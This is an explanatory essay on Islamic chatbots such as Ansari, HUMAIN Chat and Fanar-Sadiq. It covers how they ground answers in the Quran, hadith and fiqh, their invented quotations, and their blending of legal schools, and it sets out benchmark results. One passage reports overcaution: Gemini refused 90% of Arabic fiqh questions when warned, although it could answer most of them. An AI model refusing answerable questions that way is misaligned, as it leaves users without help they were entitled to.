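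*Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023) calls for pluralist ethical benchmarks on the grounds that the debate has been mostly Western. Islamic proposals are now appearing, such as *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), which bases a framework for developing and using AI on fiqh. But a benchmark has to specify which answer is correct. In the case of the son and his father's income, a pluralist benchmark would need at least two answer keys, and someone would still have to decide which one applied to a given user.

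### Recording angels and scoring algorithms

A government that makes such choices can force them on everyone. Ahmad raised this danger as early as 2016, in an essay that imagined a theocracy scoring its citizens' piety. The Quran describes angels who write down what each person does, and on the Day of Judgment everyone receives the record. Ahmad warned that scoring algorithms could take the angels' place.

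He wrote about China in that essay when the country's social credit system was at an early stage. The government had published a plan in 2014 to build the system by 2020. In 2015 an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba launched Sesame Credit, which gave its users scores between 350 and 950. Many foreign accounts at the time conflated the two, describing a single official score for every citizen.

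No national score of that kind has appeared. Sesame Credit remained a commercial scheme, and the state mostly built blacklists and records on companies. The best-known blacklist bars people who fail to obey court judgments, usually by not paying what they owe, from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. Some cities did score their residents. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started everyone at 1,000 points and then added or deducted points. At the end of 2020 the central government restricted the penalties that local authorities could impose under such schemes.

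Ahmad imagined a theocracy that would score citizens' piety and reward them for praying. The closest real example is a scoring system that penalised prayer. Around 2017, neighbourhood officials of China's atheist ruling party in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, used a form that started each resident at 100 points. They deducted ten points for being Uyghur and another ten for praying daily, and a low total marked the resident as untrustworthy. Iran is closer to the theocracy Ahmad imagined. Its authorities have enforced a religious rule by using cameras and a phone app to identify women who don't cover their hair, but this doesn't involve calculating an overall score for each person.

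A state that did reward prayer would also run into a religious objection. As Moosa explains in Arabi and colleagues, al-Ghazali thought that even the most careful observance of ritual was meaningless if it didn't make the worshipper virtuous. Muslim moralists also condemn *riya*, worship performed to be seen by others, and a state that awarded points for mosque attendance would encourage a great deal of it. A well-known hadith teaches that actions are judged by their intentions, which a camera counting visits to the mosque can't record.

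## Building scripture and religious law into chatbots

A chatbot that answers religious questions doesn't need government backing. Small teams can put one online cheaply, and many have. One such chatbot, Ansari, had handled more than 140,000 conversations by March 2026.

Most religious chatbots start from a general large language model, often one that a big technology company has already trained. Developers then adapt it in one or more of three ways. The cheapest is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen texts, such as hadith collections. In retrieval, software searches a set of approved texts for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, without changing the model.

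*Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot of the same name that combines a system prompt with retrieval. A user might ask whether an injection breaks the fast. The model, currently a version of Google's Gemini, receives the question with a list of tools for searching the Quran, hadith, an 18,000-page encyclopedia of fiqh and a work of Quranic commentary. It can request up to ten searches before it writes an answer with citations. Software runs each search and returns passages with their verse numbers or, for a hadith, its collection, number and grade of reliability. The system prompt instructs the model to follow the Sunni tradition, to cite only what the searches returned, and not to declare one side right where scholars legitimately disagree.

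### Ahmad's classification

Ahmad sorts Islamic chatbots along five axes:

- **Governance:** a state, a company or a grassroots project runs the chatbot.
- **Scope:** it covers only the Quran, only hadith, Islamic law, or religious guidance in general.
- **Authority posture:** it offers its answers as education or as something close to a fatwa.
- **Technical grounding:** developers rely on retrieval, fine-tuning or another company's model whose workings they can't see.
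- **Sectarian encoding:** it follows Sunni, Shia, Salafi, Sufi or other teaching.

HUMAIN Chat is a general assistant meant to reflect Islamic values. It has Saudi state backing and runs on ALLaM, a model trained on Arabic and Islamic texts. What it has learned about Islam is stored inside the model, where users can't inspect it. Ansari, by contrast, is an open-source project devoted to questions about Islam. Its religious texts are kept outside the model, and anyone can read its code and system prompt. Its developers present it as an aid to understanding and tell users that it doesn't replace a scholar.

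That disclaimer may not achieve much. Ahmad uses the term "algorithmic religious authority" for the legitimacy that people grant to systems that generate religious guidance. Because this authority comes from users, a chatbot can acquire it even if its developers disown it. Kadous and colleagues accept that their own system can too, and they don't think engineering can fully remove the risk.

### RabbiBot

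Ahmad had already helped to build a religious chatbot. In 2023 Joshua Fixler, a rabbi at Congregation Emanu El in Houston, enlisted him to train a model on Fixler's old sermons. Fixler asked this "RabbiBot" for a sermon about AI, which he had never preached about, and used a separate service to clone his voice from a short recording. The congregation heard the sermon on the morning of Rosh Hashanah, the Jewish new year. Fixler then told them that neither the words nor the voice had been his. He guessed that most of them had not suspected it.

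The generated sermon attributed the line "The highest degree of wisdom is benevolence" to Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher and jurist. Fixler searched for the line and found no evidence that Maimonides ever said it, as he explains in Sinai and Synapses' *Ask the Rabb-AI*, the text of what he preached that morning. He told the congregation that the AI had made it up, and he repeated the warning in eJewishPhilanthropy's *The rehumanizing project*. Tan, who covered this one-time experiment for The New York Times in 2025, noted that a casual listener would have taken the quotation for authentic.

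The mistake is a natural result of training a model on sermons. Rabbis often write "as Maimonides said" before a wise saying, so a model that imitates a rabbi's style will do the same. Nothing in the training checks these attributions against Maimonides' works. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) cites tests in which some models, particularly open-source ones, similarly invented Quranic verses to justify their answers.

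RabbiBot did little harm because Fixler checked the quotation and corrected it in front of the people who had heard it. Someone who asks a chatbot a question at home usually has nobody to check and correct the answer.

### What a single answer leaves out

Ahmad's other objections apply even when a chatbot invents nothing. For example, the Sunni schools of law disagree about whether a man has to repeat *wudu*, the washing Muslims do before prayer, after touching his wife's hand.

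The Quran lists having "touched women" among the things that require a person to purify himself before praying. Shafi'i jurists take the phrase literally, so a man's skin contact with his wife breaks his wudu regardless of what he felt. Hanafi jurists read it as a euphemism for sex, so touching her hand does not break his wudu. Maliki and Hanbali jurists generally hold that the touch breaks his wudu if it involves sexual pleasure or desire.

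Hanafis also cite a hadith in which Aisha, the Prophet's wife, reports that he kissed one of his wives and went to pray without washing again. Its weight depends on its *isnad*, the chain of people who passed it on. Al-Bukhari, the most respected Sunni hadith collector, considered the report weak because one transmitter, Habib, had not heard hadith from Urwa, the man he named as his source.

A chatbot that tells a man who has touched his spouse "No, your wudu is still valid" has given a respectable Hanafi ruling. But a Shafi'i who relies on it will pray in a state that his own school considers impure, without learning of the dispute or the doubtful link in the chain. Ahmad thinks that chatbots drift towards such answers because developers optimise them to produce one fluent response. The answer also blurs definitive and presumptive evidence. The Quran explicitly requires wudu for prayer,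 but the effect of touching a spouse rests on a disputed reading of one word, so jurists treat it as presumptive.

A better chatbot would set out the schools' positions and ask the man which school he follows. It could add that washing again would satisfy all of them. If he follows no school and only wants to know what to do, a list of opinions may not help him decide, and he would be better off with a scholar who can ask about his circumstances.

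Real chatbots' answers sometimes include disagreements between the schools of Islamic law and sometimes leave them out. In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had people in Australia and the United Kingdom put everyday questions, including "What breaks wudu?", to any chatbot they liked. The Australian answers went into the schools' differences over touching women, while the British ones were mostly shorter and kept to broad principles. The contrast probably has little to do with the countries, because participants chose their own chatbots and could ask for more detail.

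If the Shafi'i man has prayed without valid wudu, it is hard to say who is responsible. A scholar who misled him would be accountable. In Ansari's case, Google trained the model, the project's developers wrote the prompt, outside services ran the searches and other people compiled the texts, but none of them issued a ruling. Ahmad worries that responsibility can spread this way until the user has nobody to appeal to.

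Developers can prevent this if they accept a narrower system. In *IslamicLegalBench*, Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) describe a Saudi "fatwa robot" that uses only fatwas scholars have verified and connects the user to a live scholar for anything else. Scholars therefore verify or give every answer, but the robot can't answer new questions by itself.

### Ahmad's claims against the measurements

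Ahmad's paper contains no experiment. Other researchers have measured some of what he describes, mostly on models that newer ones have since replaced.

Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues built FiqhQA, a test for language models, in *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025). It has 120 questions, mainly about worship, each in English and Arabic with a reference answer for each of the four Sunni schools, which makes 960 items. One question is about the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, which the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe and the other two don't. The models had to answer in their own words for a named school. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers from the three best models.

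| Model | Hanafi (English) | Hanbali (English) | Shafi'i (English) | Maliki (English) | All schools (English) | All schools (Arabic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 | 49 | 41 | 37 | 46 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 42 | 36 | 34 | 41 | 26 |
| Fanar | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 28 |

Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did best on Hanafi law because more Hanafi material is available online. They were surprised that performance dropped in Arabic, since the rulings came from an Arabic encyclopedia. The marking was strict enough that an answer could lose its full mark for adding relevant but unrequested material. Only 17% of GPT-4o's English answers were completely wrong. GPT-4o drafted the questions and reference answers and graded every model, including itself, although people reviewed the questions and checked a sample of the grades.

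These results suggest that chatbots need to do more than name the schools. A chatbot can label a ruling "Maliki" and get Maliki law wrong, and the label will make the mistake more convincing.

Atif and colleagues also tested whether models would decline to answer when unsure. On a tenth of the questions, they told the models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt and threatened them with jail for mistakes. Gemini declined 90% of the Arabic questions and got only 1% wrong. It declined 20% of the English questions and got about 40% wrong, while GPT-4o declined none. Gemini's refusals were a poor guide to what it could answer, since without the warning it had answered 77% of the Arabic questions at least partly correctly.

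Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicMMLU*, tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic about the Quran, hadith and fiqh. Overall scores ranged from 39.8% for GPT-3.5 to 93.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, and guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4o scored 78.5% on fiqh but only 28% on FiqhQA in Arabic. The two tests cover different material, but picking a ruling from a list is also much easier than producing one, which chatbots have to do when people consult them.

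IslamicMMLU also gives a rough idea of how much retrieval helps. Fanar is an Arabic model from Qatar, and Fanar-Sadiq, from the same group, adds retrieval and specialised tools. On the Quran, Fanar scored 56.9% and Fanar-Sadiq 94.4%. The scores were 66.5% and 72.9% on hadith, and 74.5% and 77.4% on fiqh. This isn't a clean experiment, because the underlying models may differ, but a larger gain on the Quran than on fiqh makes sense. Once software has found a verse, its wording is settled, whereas a model that has found a passage of fiqh must still work out whose view it expresses and whether it fits the question.

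To test for bias between schools, Abdelaal and colleagues gave 800 of the fiqh questions four correct options, one for each school, and left these questions out of the accuracy scores. Gemini 3 Flash chose the schools almost equally often, which they treat as an absence of bias. But a Maliki who doesn't mention his school would then get another school's answer about three times in four, without being told. Ahmad calls this unannounced blending of traditions "sectarian drift", and it can happen often even in a model that is perfectly balanced between schools.

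The figures for individual models' leanings are less reliable. The paper reports that GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, which would be far beyond chance on 800 questions. It also reports that only Claude Opus 4.5's leaning remained significant after a correction for testing many models. These two results can't both be right if each model answered all 800 questions.

### Grounding is necessary but not sufficient

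Kadous and colleagues draw this lesson from running Ansari, and their results support the second half of it well. Ansari leads the IslamicMMLU leaderboard with 94.2%, but on fiqh it scored 87.2%, slightly below Gemini 3 Flash, which answered without Ansari's library. Ansari also leaned towards the Shafi'i school despite being prompted to present the main positions fairly.

In a trial during Ramadan, people rated Ansari's answers to 34 questions and found no hallucinations. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if one in twelve of Ansari's answers contained a hallucination on average, a set of 34 would have none about one time in twenty.

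The result was worse on IslamicLegalBench, a harder test with 718 items drawn from 38 legal texts and seven schools, including three outside the four Sunni schools that FiqhQA covers. Junaid Qadir, who disagrees with Ahmad about how to use *falah*, helped create the test. Ansari answered 64.5% of the items correctly and hallucinated on 21.4%. GPT-5, without retrieval, answered 67.7% correctly and hallucinated on 21.3%.

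Elmahjub and colleagues favoured texts that are hard to find online, so Ansari's library probably lacked many of the answers. A chatbot that asserts only what it retrieves should decline to answer in such cases, but Ansari declined only 0.4% of the items. It did much better on questions with a false premise, such as one that presents a Hanafi legal work as Maliki. Ansari challenged the premise 96.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5.

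The claim that grounding is necessary has less evidence for it. Gemini 3 Flash scored 99.3% on IslamicMMLU's Quran questions without retrieval. But this shows only that it could recognise the right option, and a user who wants to check a quotation still needs a reference.

### What the recommendations could fix

Ahmad recommends that chatbots cite their sources, label the school behind each ruling and admit uncertainty, and that scholars review them.

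Citations help most with invented quotations, and software can also check quotations from the Quran directly. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) looks up the exact verse and validates quotations instead of relying on the model's wording. According to *Fanar 2.0* (2026), the system finds Quranic text in a draft answer and replaces it with the verified verse, and the websites IslamWeb and IslamOnline already use it. Hadith are harder to check because the same report often circulates in several wordings. A hadith's collection and number would at least let a reader look up its isnad. Akbar and colleagues found that chatbots commonly omitted the number but rarely gave references that looked invented. Quotation checkers also can't detect when a real citation fails to support the ruling beside it.

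Labelling answers by school of law would directly address the problem of giving a single answer about wudu, provided that the labels are right. Admitting uncertainty could restore the difference between definitive and presumptive evidence, but a chatbot would need to separate "I don't know", which describes a gap in the system, from "the jurists disagree", which reports something known about the law. Ahmad points out that chatbots easily confuse the two, and the warning in FiqhQA encouraged only "I don't know".

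Only review by scholars addresses who is responsible for a chatbot's answers. Ahmad suggests advisory boards of jurists, checks on model updates and a way for scholars to correct mistakes. The checks on updates matter because Ansari has already moved from GPT models to Claude and then through two versions of Gemini, and a board's approval of one version would not cover the next. Responsibility stays scattered unless the board's members agree to answer for what the chatbot tells people and developers have to follow their advice.

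### The case for access

Ahmad also sees benefits in chatbots, which can lower barriers of language, money and institutional access and are available at any hour. Ansari works in more than 25 languages, lets people ask questions without an account and costs the project roughly ten US cents per conversation. Its users ask about having anaesthesia during a fast, or how to motivate a teenager who has stopped praying. Imams and teachers use it to draft sermons and lessons.

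For many of these people, the realistic alternative to a specialised chatbot is a general one, and they may never have had access to a qualified scholar. Kadous and colleagues report that in mid-2025, ChatGPT's answers to users included washing the knees as a preferred step of wudu, which no school of Islamic law teaches. A specialised chatbot can be clearly better than that and still much worse than a scholar. Ahmad wants chatbots to assist scholars, and some religious authorities are stricter. Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama, for example, prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas.

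These chatbots should be most useful to people who have no scholar nearby or can't read the sources, but those people are also the least able to spot a mistake. Little of the testing covers their languages. FiqhQA is in English and Arabic and IslamicMMLU is only in Arabic, so neither measures how accurately chatbots answer questions in Swahili, for example.
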